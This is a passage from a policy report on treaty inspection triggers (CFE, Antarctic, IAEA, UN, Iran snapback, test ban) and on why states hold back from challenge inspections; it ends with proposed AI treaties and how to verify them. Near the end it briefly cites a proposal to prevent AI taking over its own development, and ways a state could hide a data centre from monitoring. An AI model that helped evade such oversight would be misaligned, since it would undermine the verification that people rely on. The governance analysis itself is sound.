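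The inspections of Russia ended because of a wider quarrel over NATO's enlargement and Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova. Quotas had made inspections routine for 15 years. Russia was receiving about 50 a year, according to the Arms Control Association, when it suspended the treaty in December 2007 and stopped admitting teams. Graef recounts in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* that NATO members stopped applying the treaty to Russia in 2011, after talks to save it had failed. Russia withdrew in November 2023, and NATO then suspended its own participation.

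### Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions. Its consultative parties are the 29 countries that do substantial research in Antarctica and take part in decisions about it. Under Article VII, any of them may send inspectors to any station at any time. Inspectors may also examine equipment, as well as ships and aircraft where they load or unload. The treaty has no council that could stop an inspection, and the host has no right to refuse one.

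The first governments to use this right took care to keep inspections friendly. New Zealand began in 1963 by inspecting two stations belonging to the United States, a close ally. The next year the United States inspected several countries' stations, including two Soviet ones. CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, by a former State Department official who led a later inspection, quotes Secretary of State Dean Rusk's instructions to the 1964 team. Rusk told them to remember that all the states active in Antarctica had been "both friendly and cooperative" with the United States there. The American government also published its findings, hoping to show the Soviet Union, which was resisting inspections in other negotiations, that inspectors need not be hostile.

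The treaty's secretariat had counted 60 inspections by February 2020, and many of them covered several stations. The United States had made 17. Britain's eight had covered 138 sites. China had made two, and Russia had joined the United States for two in 2012. Australia carried out another in December 2023, inspecting two stations and a French supply ship.

An inspection trip that covers many countries doesn't single out any of them. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections* describes one trip on which a team from Britain, Peru and Australia visited stations run by 11 countries, including China, Russia and Britain itself.

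In early 2020 an American team inspected an Italian station, a South Korean station and one that China was building on Inexpressible Island. It notified all three about 36 hours before reaching the first. The inspectors had full access and found no weapons. They found military personnel at the Italian and South Korean stations, which the treaty allows if they are supporting research. Their main concern was that an emergency at one station could divert American resources from planned work, so they encouraged China to communicate more with the other two stations. They also urged China to submit a final environmental assessment, which it did the following year. An Australian team visited the Chinese site that season too, as well as a Russian station that nobody had inspected on the ground since 1983. The Australians also had full access and found no breaches.

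Cost limits inspections more than diplomacy does, because polar ships and aircraft are expensive. Press and McGee (2026) write in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* that inspectors rarely visit many stations and have never visited some. Most stations also receive notice before a team arrives, for safety reasons. Some academics doubt that inspectors could recognise equipment with both scientific and military uses, such as a satellite receiver. The clean record is therefore good evidence that nobody has built an obvious military base, but much weaker evidence about what the equipment at each station can do.

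### Special inspections by the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which have renounced nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to make them. Its standard agreement with these states lets it request a special inspection if it considers the information it has, including the state's explanations, inadequate for doing its job. An international official makes the request, so no government has to accuse another.

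After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was monitoring its declared sites. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of member governments, responded in February 1992 by reaffirming that special inspections could cover undeclared sites. *Advancing the Law of Weapons Control* (Gualtieri, Kellman and colleagues, 1995) reports that experts advising the agency also recommended borrowing from the CWC's new rules for challenge inspections, including managed access.

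In 1992 Romania's new government invited the agency to carry out the first special inspection, to examine nuclear work done under Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator Romanians had overthrown in 1989. Like Syria's government after Assad, it had good reason to expose its predecessor. The agency confirmed that Ceaușescu's scientists had secretly separated about a tenth of a gram of plutonium in 1985. The board informed the Security Council, but no one sought to punish Romania.

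North Korea was the first country to receive an unwelcome demand for inspection. It had declared separating a small amount of plutonium, but the agency's samples suggested it had done so more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, requested access to two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to hold waste from this work. North Korea called them military sites and refused. The board, which had seen American satellite photographs of the sites, backed Blix's request. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the board referred the case to the Security Council.

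The Council urged North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 the United States negotiated a deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production and put off the question of the two sites. The special inspection never took place, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Blix's request established publicly that North Korea was hiding something and probably helped bring about the freeze. But it also showed that a refusal could quickly turn into a crisis that the agency could not resolve.

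The agency also had clear grounds for a special inspection in Syria. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in the east of the country, which the United States later said was a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. It then refused to let them return or visit three other places that might have been connected to the site. Some former IAEA officials called for a special inspection, but neither Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the agency until 2009, nor his successor, Yukiya Amano, requested one.

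Several things probably discouraged them. Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building, so a visit to the main site was likely to reveal less than it would have in 2007. Syria would probably have refused, as North Korea had, and the agency would again have had to turn to a divided Security Council. The agency could also reach a conclusion without a special inspection. In May 2011 Amano reported that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month the board found Syria in breach, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions, and referred it to the Security Council, which took no action.

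Since 1997 many states have also accepted an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more kinds of places, usually at 24 hours' notice. The agency uses this access routinely. It now needs special inspections less, because it can often visit a suspicious site without using a procedure widely associated with North Korea.

### The Secretary-General's investigations

The UN Secretary-General can investigate reports that someone has used chemical or biological weapons. Any UN member can bring him a report, whether or not the accused state has joined a weapons treaty, and he decides whether to send experts. The General Assembly gave this power its present form in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the next year. The Council does not vote on individual cases, so no permanent member can veto an investigation. To visit a site, the experts need the consent of whoever controls it.

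Most of the investigations took place during the Iran–Iraq war. Iran asked for help, and in 1984 a UN team examined wounded soldiers and unexploded bombs there and confirmed the use of mustard gas and the nerve agent tabun. Further missions followed in most years until the war ended in 1988. In 1986 the experts named Iraq as the user, and the Security Council condemned it in a statement, but Iraq continued its attacks. In 1992 the Secretary-General sent teams to Mozambique and Azerbaijan, and neither team confirmed an attack.

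The most recent investigation began in March 2013, when Syria's government asked for one after an alleged attack near Aleppo that it blamed on rebels. Britain and France wanted the team to examine other incidents, and the argument over access lasted almost five months. The inspectors had been in Damascus for three days when rockets hit Ghouta on 21 August. They reached the area within a week, and on 16 September they reported "clear and convincing evidence" that the rockets had contained sarin. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets.

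The Secretary-General's procedure, much like the OPCW's technical assistance visits, has worked best when the requesting government controlled the evidence. Iran, for example, could show the experts its own wounded soldiers. The procedure would be far less useful against a secret laboratory, because it covers only alleged use and gives the experts no right to enter another country.

### Snapback

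The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments expected Russia or China to protect Iran in the Security Council, so they insisted on two procedures that no single ally of Iran could block.

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, if Iran and the IAEA could not agree within 14 days on access to a suspicious site, the dispute went to a commission of Iran, China, Russia, France, Germany, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Any five members could tell Iran what to do, so the Western members could outvote the others. The process could take up to 24 days. The IAEA is not known to have used it.

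The other procedure, snapback, could restore the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. Security Council Resolution 2231 let any participant in the deal complain to the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council adopted a new resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and none could use its veto to block them, as permanent members normally can.

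The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Most of the Council replied that the United States was no longer a participant and had no right to complain. The Council took no action, so the attempt failed without a vote or veto. The drafters had not settled clearly enough who could start the procedure.

By 2025 the case against Iran was much stronger. The German Federal Foreign Office describes Iran's violations of the deal as continuous and increasing since 2019, and IAEA reports had documented its growing stock of highly enriched uranium. The right to use snapback was also due to expire on 18 October 2025. France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback on 28 August. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran accounted for its enriched uranium, resumed talks with Washington and let inspectors back into its nuclear sites, which Israel and the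 United States had bombed in June.

Iran did not meet their terms. On 19 September only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China declared the procedure invalid and said they would not enforce the sanctions. Snapback had worked as its designers intended, because no veto could stop the sanctions from returning, but it could not force Iran to admit inspectors. By late November 2025 they had still not visited the bombed enrichment sites.

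### The test ban and its shared data

No state can yet request an inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several have not. But the treaty gives all its members much of the evidence they would need to judge a request.

A worldwide network of stations monitors the ground, oceans and air for explosions, and samples the air for radioactive material. All members receive the data in raw and analysed form, according to Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. To be 90 per cent sure of evading the seismic stations, a state would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive. The network recorded all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017, so other governments did not have to rely on American or South Korean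 intelligence to know that something had exploded.

The IAEA's agreements with states forbid it from sharing most of what it learns from inspections, although it reports to its board. A government that doubts another's nuclear declarations must rely largely on its own intelligence or the agency's conclusions.

Britain has argued that no remote method can show beyond doubt that an underground explosion was nuclear, so inspectors may have to visit the site. A state requesting an inspection must say what happened when it asked the suspected state for an explanation, or why it did not ask. The treaty's executive council then has 96 hours to decide, and 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. Any 22 council members can therefore stop the inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away.

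The US National Academy of Sciences has warned that the council might demand so much evidence that it never approves an inspection. Shared data should reduce this risk for a large explosion. They help least with a very small one, when an inspection would be most useful, because the stations might record an ambiguous signal or nothing at all. The accuser would then have to persuade 30 governments with its own satellite images or secret intelligence, as the United States has had to do over Sudan.

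### Comparing the designs

The table sets these procedures beside the CWC's challenge inspection.

| Procedure | Who starts it | Implies blame | Who can block it | Evidence shared | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFE challenge inspection | Any member with quota left | No | The inspected state | Inspection reports, with most members | 16 by the United States alone in 1992–96 |
| Antarctic inspection | Any consultative party | No | Nobody | Published reports | More than 60 |
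| IAEA special inspection | The agency | Yes, unless invited | The inspected state, by breaking its agreement | Mainly with the agency's board | One by invitation, one refused |
| Secretary-General's investigation | The Secretary-General, after a report from any UN member | Usually | Whoever controls the site | Published reports | Iran–Iraq war, Mozambique, Azerbaijan, Syria |
| Snapback | Any participant in the deal | Yes | Nine Council members, if no permanent member vetoes | IAEA reports | One failed attempt, one success |
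| Test-ban inspection | Any member | Yes | 22 of 51 council members | Monitoring data, with all members | Not in force |
| CWC challenge inspection | Any member | Yes | 31 of 41 Council members | Final report, with all members | Never requested |

States have regularly used only the two procedures that imply no blame. Under the CFE, a host could turn inspectors away within two hours without breaking the treaty, whereas a CWC member may not refuse a challenge inspection. Yet the United States alone made 16 challenge inspections under the CFE in less than four years. Making the CWC's inspections even harder to block would therefore probably not persuade states to request one.

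However, states sometimes use a procedure even when it requires them to accuse another state openly, as France, Germany and Britain did with Iran in 2025. They could cite the IAEA's published findings instead of their own intelligence, they did not need to win a vote, and they would lose the right to act if they waited past October. They were also certain to bring back sanctions, which they wanted, whereas a state that requests a challenge inspection can be certain only of a dispute and a report.

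Letting an international official request an inspection has not been enough to ensure that the power is used either. The IAEA has not demanded a special inspection since North Korea refused one in 1993. Its officials need not fear a retaliatory inspection, but they must still consider what happens if the state refuses. The UN Secretary-General has been more willing to act, mostly where the host government wanted his experts to come.

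It is harder to tell whether sharing evidence makes states more willing to act. CFE and Antarctic inspectors shared their findings afterwards, which may have built trust, but they did not need evidence to start an inspection. Only the test ban treaty gives every member detailed monitoring data before anyone requests an inspection, and no state has been able to use its inspection procedure.

Seven procedures are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, and the treaties differ in much more than their rules. Tanks are easy to count, and a host can show them to a foreign officer without revealing much. An Antarctic research station has few secrets compared with a defence laboratory. The CFE inspections also began as the Cold War ended, when Soviet troops were leaving central Europe and several eastern countries hoped to join NATO. Governments may accept inspections that imply no accusation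 mainly where they have little to hide, which would explain both the rules and their frequent use.

Frequent inspections do not necessarily catch cheating, either. The American and Australian teams that inspected Antarctica in 2020 found no breaches, and CFE inspectors could not enter Chechnya. A small hidden laboratory could easily go undetected through years of inspections spread evenly across a country.

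A quota also lets a government act on a suspicion without voicing it. If the United States had seen something odd in a satellite photograph of Belarus, it could have used one of its ordinary CFE inspections to check, and Belarus would not have known whether a suspicion had prompted the inspection. Britain's 1989 proposal for "ad hoc inspections" would have given the CWC something similar. But inspections can seem ordinary only if innocent countries receive them too, so a quota would also have brought the extra factory inspections that developing countries objected to at the time.

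## Why states hold back: the explanations tested

CWC members lack the cover that a CFE quota provided, so they have to decide whether an open accusation is worth the trouble. Diplomats and scholars have offered at least seven reasons why governments might hold back. Most of these would explain why a government keeps quiet, but fewer can explain why the United States publicly accused Iran and Sudan, imposed sanctions and never requested an inspection.

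### Exposed intelligence sources

Evidence of hidden weapons often comes from informants, intercepted messages or satellites. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) argues that governments often want to reveal such evidence but fear giving away how they got it. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* develops the point with the example of Germany, which released drone photographs during the wars in the former Yugoslavia. The pictures alerted Serbian leaders, who could then return to the mass graves and scatter the evidence.

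A government could instead publish its conclusion without the details. Carnegie and Carson, in a draft of *Secrets in Global Governance*, think this usually fails, because outsiders cannot check the conclusion and they know the accuser has an interest in it. The American finding on Sudan ran into this problem.

Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, propose that governments share secret evidence with an international organisation that checks it and publishes only its conclusions. They tested the idea with new data on intelligence that governments had given to the IAEA and an analysis of the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. They report that when the agency got better at protecting secrets, governments shared more intelligence and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The effect on sharing is easier to believe than the effect on facilities, because the end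 of the Cold War and the growth of the agency's powers after 1990 could each have discouraged secret programmes.

Secrecy inside an organisation also has drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, wrote that many IAEA members were "out of the loop" as the agency began searching many kinds of data for signs of hidden nuclear work. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both the agencies that give it and the organisations that receive it, but considers it critical to verification.

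The OPCW must also protect confidential information, but this would help an accuser less than it does at the IAEA. The IAEA can act on a tip in its own name, so the informant can stay anonymous. Under Article IX, a member state has to make the request itself and name the site, which shows the host where the accuser has been looking.

Fear of exposing intelligence sources probably explains why the United States kept its evidence on Sudan secret, but it explains less well why no government requested a challenge inspection. The CWC sets no standard of proof for a request, and opponents would need 31 of the Council's 41 votes to stop one. Since September 2026, any government could have based a request on the leaked Sudanese documents without risking a source of its own. In Syria, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites, which revealed their interest in those sites at least as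 clearly as a request would have.

### Fear of a counter-inspection

Tucker expected the fear of retaliation to influence any decision to request a challenge inspection. The accused government could respond by demanding to inspect a defence laboratory or naval base in the requesting state, and the red-light rule would make its request as hard to stop as the original one.

The threat of a retaliatory inspection should worry some governments much more than others. Many CWC members have no secret site worth protecting, so retaliation could do little more than waste their time and irritate them. But those members seldom have evidence of a violation. The governments most likely to discover one also have the most to lose from a retaliatory inspection. Carnegie and Carson name nine countries with strong intelligence services: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Britain, Germany, France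 and Israel. All except Germany have nuclear weapons, and therefore sites they would be very reluctant to open to inspectors.

The American record supports the explanation that states hold back because they fear being inspected in return. Congress gave the president legal power to turn inspectors away, and officials already had to consider Cuba's accusations about Guantánamo Bay. However, there is no direct evidence, since no government is known to have threatened a counter-inspection to stop a request. Managed access should also limit the damage from a counter-inspection, as the British trials suggested.

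### An empty search or a closed door

An inspection can fail because the inspectors find nothing, which lets the accused government claim innocence. Tucker's participants expected many inconclusive searches. An inspection can also fail because the host refuses access, as North Korea did in 1993, which leaves the accuser to decide what to do next.

The risk of an empty search depends on what the inspectors are looking for. Medetomidine in an Iranian laboratory or chlorine in a Sudanese waterworks has an innocent explanation, but filled munitions do not. Post-Assad Syria is a rough guide to the odds. Judging by the sites the OPCW had visited by late May 2026, a single visit had about a one-in-five chance of finding something useful, even with the host's help.

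Refusing an inspection openly breaks the treaty, so a refusal can still help the accuser. How much it helps depends on whether other governments are then willing to act, and in 2018 Assad had little reason to fear that they would.

This explanation fits Iran, Syria and Russia well. It has fit Sudan less well since the leak, because the documents point to two sites and to munitions, and the government says it is ready to cooperate with the OPCW.

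### Cheaper substitutes

The OPCW has usually dealt with failures to comply by helping the state correct them. Trapp, who worked for the organisation for 13 years, describes a range of responses, from informal questions and technical assistance to Council decisions that set specific targets for a state. He thinks these methods worked well until the chemical attacks in Syria, which polarised the members.

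If a government can get an answer quietly, a challenge inspection looks needlessly aggressive. This largely explains why states didn't request one over Salisbury, Alexei Navalny or Ukraine, where the accusers held the samples and could invite the OPCW to test them. It also partly explains the Syrian case, because the special investigative bodies could identify attackers and a challenge inspection normally could not.

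But these methods are poor substitutes when the evidence is inside the accused country, as it would be at Shikhany or in Iran. In several cases the real alternatives were sanctions and air strikes, which let governments punish a suspected violator without first establishing the facts.

### One state pays and everyone benefits

A government that requests an inspection suffers the diplomatic harm alone, but every member receives the report and is safer if inspectors find a hidden arsenal. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Suppose each of the 193 members would gain 5 points from a discovery, or 965 in total, and the government requesting the inspection would lose 40. The inspection is worthwhile for the membership as a whole, but no single government gains enough to request it.

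Britain seems to have been free-riding when it left the American finding on Sudan to Sudan's own investigators. Free-riding explains American behaviour less convincingly, because the United States has paid for much costlier action than an inspection, including the missile strikes on Syria. Governments can also share the burden. Forty-five of them jointly questioned Russia in 2021, and five did so through the Executive Council in 2026.

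### Publicity that makes violations look common

Exposing a violation can also weaken the rule it broke. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, describe two ways this can happen. Other states may conclude that cheating is common and would bring them little disgrace, or a neighbour may feel threatened by the violation and arm itself in response.

The model describes an "enforcer", a well-informed state that wants the rule to survive. The enforcer discovers that state A has broken the rule and must decide whether to tell state B. It benefits from each state that complies and loses a little by hiding a violation. The table uses invented values, with 10 points gained for each complying state and 1 point lost for hiding. It assumes that B would keep complying if it never found out.

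| | A gives up if exposed | A persists, B still complies | A persists, B follows A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer publicises | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Enforcer hides it | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The enforcer should hide a violation only in the last column, where publicity would not stop A and would lose B as well.

They then examined 13 secret nuclear programmes that were active after the norm against proliferation took shape in the late 1960s, relying heavily on declassified American documents. For each programme they asked whether American officials expected the country to back down and whether they expected others to copy it. The United States hid what it knew about five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. It publicised the other eight. All 13 decisions match the model, although other factors were also enough to explain the Pakistani case.

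Israel is the clearest example. By 1969 American officials believed it had a weapon and would not give it up. They feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection and that countries outside the region would hesitate to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the programme quiet.

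The United States expected pressure to work on South Korea. Officials alerted possible nuclear suppliers, leaked the story to newspapers and threatened to cut military aid, and in 1976 Seoul suspended its programme. Protecting friends cannot alone explain Washington's choices, because South Korea was an ally and India and Iraq were not. The study's weaker point is its broad definition of publicity, which includes private talks with other governments and so makes some of the eight cases look more open than they were.

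In a 2019 interview with E-International Relations, Austin Carson said that the harm done by publicity depends largely on whether the violation can be reversed. By that standard, there was a case for keeping quiet about Assad's arsenal and Iran's alleged one. The United States publicised both, so fear of publicity cannot explain why it did not request an inspection in either country.

The theory may matter more for cases outsiders have never heard of. If a government had discovered a secret chemical programme and decided to say nothing, the public record would look exactly as it does now. Carnegie and Carson warn that once states know an enforcer sometimes hides violations, they may suspect hidden cheating even where there is none.

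### Disuse that raises the stakes

By 2002, five years after the treaty took effect, some officials and analysts already worried that challenge inspections would lose credibility if nobody used them. Tucker expected the first one to influence all later ones and to set a precedent for nuclear and biological inspections. He also warned that a badly run first inspection could damage the treaty. Each further year without a request makes the first one more significant and gives governments more reason to leave it to another state.

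Disuse cannot have caused the initial reluctance, because governments were already holding back in the late 1990s, when the procedure was new. Disuse also need not be permanent. Governments left the formal clarification request unused for more than two decades, then used it repeatedly in 2025 and 2026, although such a request is a much smaller step than an inspection.

### Whether an unused right deters

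An inspection procedure that nobody uses may still deter violations. The negotiators intended challenge inspections to discourage secret production as well as detect it, and John Bolton called them "a deterrent to would-be violators" in his 2002 speech. On this view, governments seldom cheat because they know inspectors could come, so other governments seldom need to request inspections.

Deterrence depends on how likely a government considering cheating thinks an inspection is. Suppose a government values a secret stockpile at 20 points and would lose 500 if it were discovered. It should comply if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 4 per cent. If an inspection would find the stockpile three times in ten, the government must think the chance of a request is above about 13 per cent to be deterred. Nearly three decades without a request give it good reason to think the chance is lower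 than that. The right to request an inspection could still force a cheat to keep its programme small and well hidden, which would be of some benefit.

The threat of a challenge inspection did not deter Syria, but it may have deterred others. Cases of cheating cannot settle the question, because they include only governments that the threat failed to deter. Members' compliance is also weak evidence for deterrence, because most of them probably do not want chemical weapons anyway.

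Better evidence would come from inside governments that were tempted to cheat, such as the Assad-era records that Syria's new authorities have given the OPCW. If Assad's officials spread their weapons among small sites because they expected a challenge inspection, the unused right had some effect, but it probably had none if they never planned for one. Researchers could also look at whether states correct their declarations when others start discussing a request for an inspection. Another test is what happens to suspicions. If the threat of inspection deters cheating, well-supported suspicions should be rare and should fade when governments look into them, whereas if accusers are paralysed, suspicions should pile up unresolved, as they have with Iran since the 1990s.

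The threat of a challenge inspection may deter governments with little interest in chemical weapons but not the few that badly want them.

### Human rights complaints

Governments are just as hesitant to accuse one another over human rights. Since 1979, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has let states that opt in to its complaint procedure complain about each other, and none is known to have done so. The UN convention against racial discrimination gives all its members this right automatically, but no state used it for almost half a century. In 2018, Qatar complained about Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were blockading it, and Palestine complained about Israel.

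States have brought cases against each other more often under the European Convention on Human Rights, but only a few dozen times since the 1950s, while individuals have brought hundreds of thousands of cases. Many of the state cases are between governments already in open conflict, such as Ukraine and Russia. Those governments had little goodwill left to lose, as did Cuba when it accused the United States over the crop insects.

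Governments avoid filing human rights complaints against each other, even though such complaints do not open weapons laboratories to inspection. These complaints often need no secret intelligence either, since victims and journalists can supply the evidence. Fear of exposing sources or provoking a counter-inspection therefore cannot be the only reason states hold back, and the damage an accusation does to relations between states must matter a good deal. The comparison is imperfect because victims can often file complaints themselves, without relying on a foreign government.

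Retaliation in kind does happen in this field. In September 2021 Armenia sued Azerbaijan at the International Court of Justice under the racial discrimination convention, and Azerbaijan sued Armenia a week later.

The exceptions also suggest that accusing another state is easier with partners. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands shared the burden of bringing a case against Greece's military government in 1967, although none of them was in conflict with it. European investigators established that Greece had tortured prisoners. Greece then left the Council of Europe, the body behind the convention, and returned only after the dictatorship fell. When The Gambia took Myanmar to the International Court of Justice in 2019 over the treatment of the Rohingya, it had the support of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation and could draw on a detailed UN investigation.

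### A model of the decision

Carnegie and Carson reason that a state will share intelligence when the benefits of exposing a violator exceed the costs. A decision to request an inspection involves a few more costs, but the same logic applies. A state should request one if

p × G > S + (r × R) + (1 − p) × E

Here p is the chance that inspectors find a violation, and G is the value of that finding. S is the harm from exposing intelligence sources, r is the chance of retaliation, and R is the harm retaliation would do. E is the harm from ending up with nothing, either because inspectors found no violation or because the host refused the inspection.

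The numbers below are invented to show how the parts interact. The starting case assumes a 30 per cent chance of a finding worth 100, a loss of 10 from harm to sources, a 40 per cent chance of retaliation that would bring a loss of 50, and a loss of 40 if the inspection fails.

| Case | Expected gain | Expected cost | Request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 10 + 20 + 28 = 58 | No |
| Sources are safe | 30 | 0 + 20 + 28 = 48 | No |
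| No retaliation | 30 | 10 + 0 + 28 = 38 | No |
| Failure costs 10 instead of 40 | 30 | 10 + 20 + 7 = 37 | No |
| Chance of a finding rises to 60% | 60 | 10 + 20 + 16 = 46 | Yes |
| Five states share the costs of retaliation and failure | 30 | 10 + 4 + 5.6 = 19.6 | Yes |

With these numbers, raising the odds of a finding above 50 per cent is enough to reverse the decision, because better odds both increase the expected gain and reduce the risk of failure. Removing any one of the drawbacks in the starting case does not reverse it, but removing two can. Different numbers would give different answers, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real government.

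A state must also compare the inspection with its other options. When the chance of a finding is 60 per cent, a request is worth 14 points overall. If sanctions are worth 20 points to the same government, it will choose sanctions unless the chance of a finding is above 64 per cent.

The formula does not fit Russia's 2022 complaint under the BWC, because Russia had almost no chance of getting an investigation. The complaint makes sense only if Russia valued the accusation itself. A government that wants publicity will accept poor odds of an investigation, even when a government that wants the facts would wait for better ones. The procedure may therefore attract weak cases and deter some strong ones.

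### Possible remedies

States could start using challenge inspections in a small dispute. These inspections can also check whether a state has declared everything it should, so a government could request one over a possibly undeclared chemical plant without alleging a secret arsenal. The host would have less reason to retaliate, and finding nothing would cause little embarrassment. New Zealand's 1963 inspection of American stations in Antarctica set a similar friendly precedent. But the CWC requires a genuine concern, so two allies could not stage an inspection. A friendly first case would also reveal little about how a hostile host would behave, and the host might win favorable limits on inspectors' access that later hosts would demand too.

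Joint requests look more promising. They spread the diplomatic damage, and the accused government would have to choose whom to punish. Which states join matters more than how many do. Five NATO members would probably rely on much the same intelligence, and outsiders might count them as one accuser. A better group would include a neighbour of the suspected state and a government with no secret laboratories. One member could supply the intelligence and another make the formal request, so that any counter-inspection would fall on a country with little to hide. The government supplying the evidence would have to trust its partners to protect that evidence. Carson doubted in 2019 that other countries still had much confidence in American secrecy, which could make such an arrangement harder for the United States.

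Tucker's participants wanted accusers to lower expectations by presenting an inspection as a way to clarify a concern. This requires no extra resources and would reduce the damage from a search that finds nothing. In the model, however, cutting that damage by three quarters still leaves the starting case 7 points short. Lowering expectations would work best alongside a joint request.

Asking privately first is also easy, and a refusal to answer would strengthen a later request. But it warns the other side. Large production equipment is difficult to remove without trace, but someone cleared 75 cylinders from a Syrian base while the OPCW was waiting to visit. An accuser worried about movable weapons should probably skip the questions, as Article IX allows. In other cases, it could set a deadline in advance and say it will request an inspection if the answers are inadequate. Without a deadline,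 questions can replace the inspection they were meant to prepare for. Sudan's clarification process has lasted almost a year and a half.

None of this would help the BWC much, because making it easier to complain would not overcome a veto in the Security Council. BWC members would first need a way to establish facts that does not depend on the Council.

### Which explanations survive

Fear of a failed inspection and the availability of other options together fit the widest range of cases. They explain why governments with serious evidence against Iran, Syria and Russia chose sanctions, missiles or invited visits. The risks of retaliation and of exposing sources are plausible additional reasons, mainly for the few powerful states that collect most of the evidence, but they are hard to confirm because governments do not publish the discussions in which they decide against a request. Free-riding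 helps explain why other members left the matter to those states. Disuse probably adds to the reluctance, but it came too late to have caused it. The theory about harmful publicity fits secret nuclear diplomacy much better than chemical weapons cases in which the accusation was already public.

Sudan is the hardest case to explain with this ranking. Since September 2026, governments have had published evidence about particular sites, they have not needed to risk their own sources, and Sudan has said it is willing to cooperate. The war and the OPCW's lack of money are real obstacles, and three months is a short time for a diplomatic decision. But if the money returns, Sudan's answers are still inadequate, and governments remain silent, that would suggest that making an accusation deters them more than the risk of finding nothing.

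## Inspection triggers in an agreement on AI

No treaty in force as of early December 2026 limits how fast anyone may develop AI or lets one state demand an inspection of another's AI work. Researchers have drafted agreements that would do both, and the most detailed draft borrows several procedures from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The triggers proposed so far

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, fears that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI researchers, proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also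 drew on the CWC.

MIRI's draft treaty limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would require monitoring of runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations (Belfield, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024), so the treaty would ban any run more than a twentieth that size.

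A new agency, the ISIA, would enforce these limits. *Article III* of the draft treaty, published with commentary on the If Anyone Builds It website, would give it an Executive Council, a Director-General and a Technical Secretariat, like those of the OPCW.

Article X of the draft in *If Anyone Builds It* covers both challenge inspections and intelligence. One division of the agency would receive information from member governments through confidential channels, which could be anonymous. If the agency could act on such a tip in its own name, as the IAEA can, governments would have less reason to worry about exposing a source.

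Another article adapts the CWC's clarification request. The questioned state would have five days to reply instead of ten, because digital developments can spread quickly. The commentary on *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that even five days may be too long. The Council could recommend sanctions and take a case to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are both permanent members of the Security Council, so each could veto binding sanctions against itself.

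The draft also bans some kinds of research, which the agency could not check by counting chips. Article IX suggests interviewing researchers, monitoring where they live and work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations.

Three earlier reports on AI verification discuss how to detect violations more than who should report them. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, comes closest to discussing triggers. He notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with a limited AI system whose powers governments can expand quickly once they want to. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten ways to detect violations, only five of which work without the suspected state's cooperation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify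 International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections could often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet.

In late 2026 the companies made their own proposals. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI developers adopt "common limits", which each would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles, which include placing outside evaluators in AI companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. These proposals are aimed at companies and national legislators, and none depends on one state accusing another.

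### What an accuser could see from outside

A large data centre is difficult to hide. Wasil and colleagues suggest using satellites to look for its cooling equipment and heat, and checking electricity use, customs records and large payments for chips. They also note that a government could try to avoid detection by putting the building underground, pumping the heat into a lake, or placing the data centre inside a power station.

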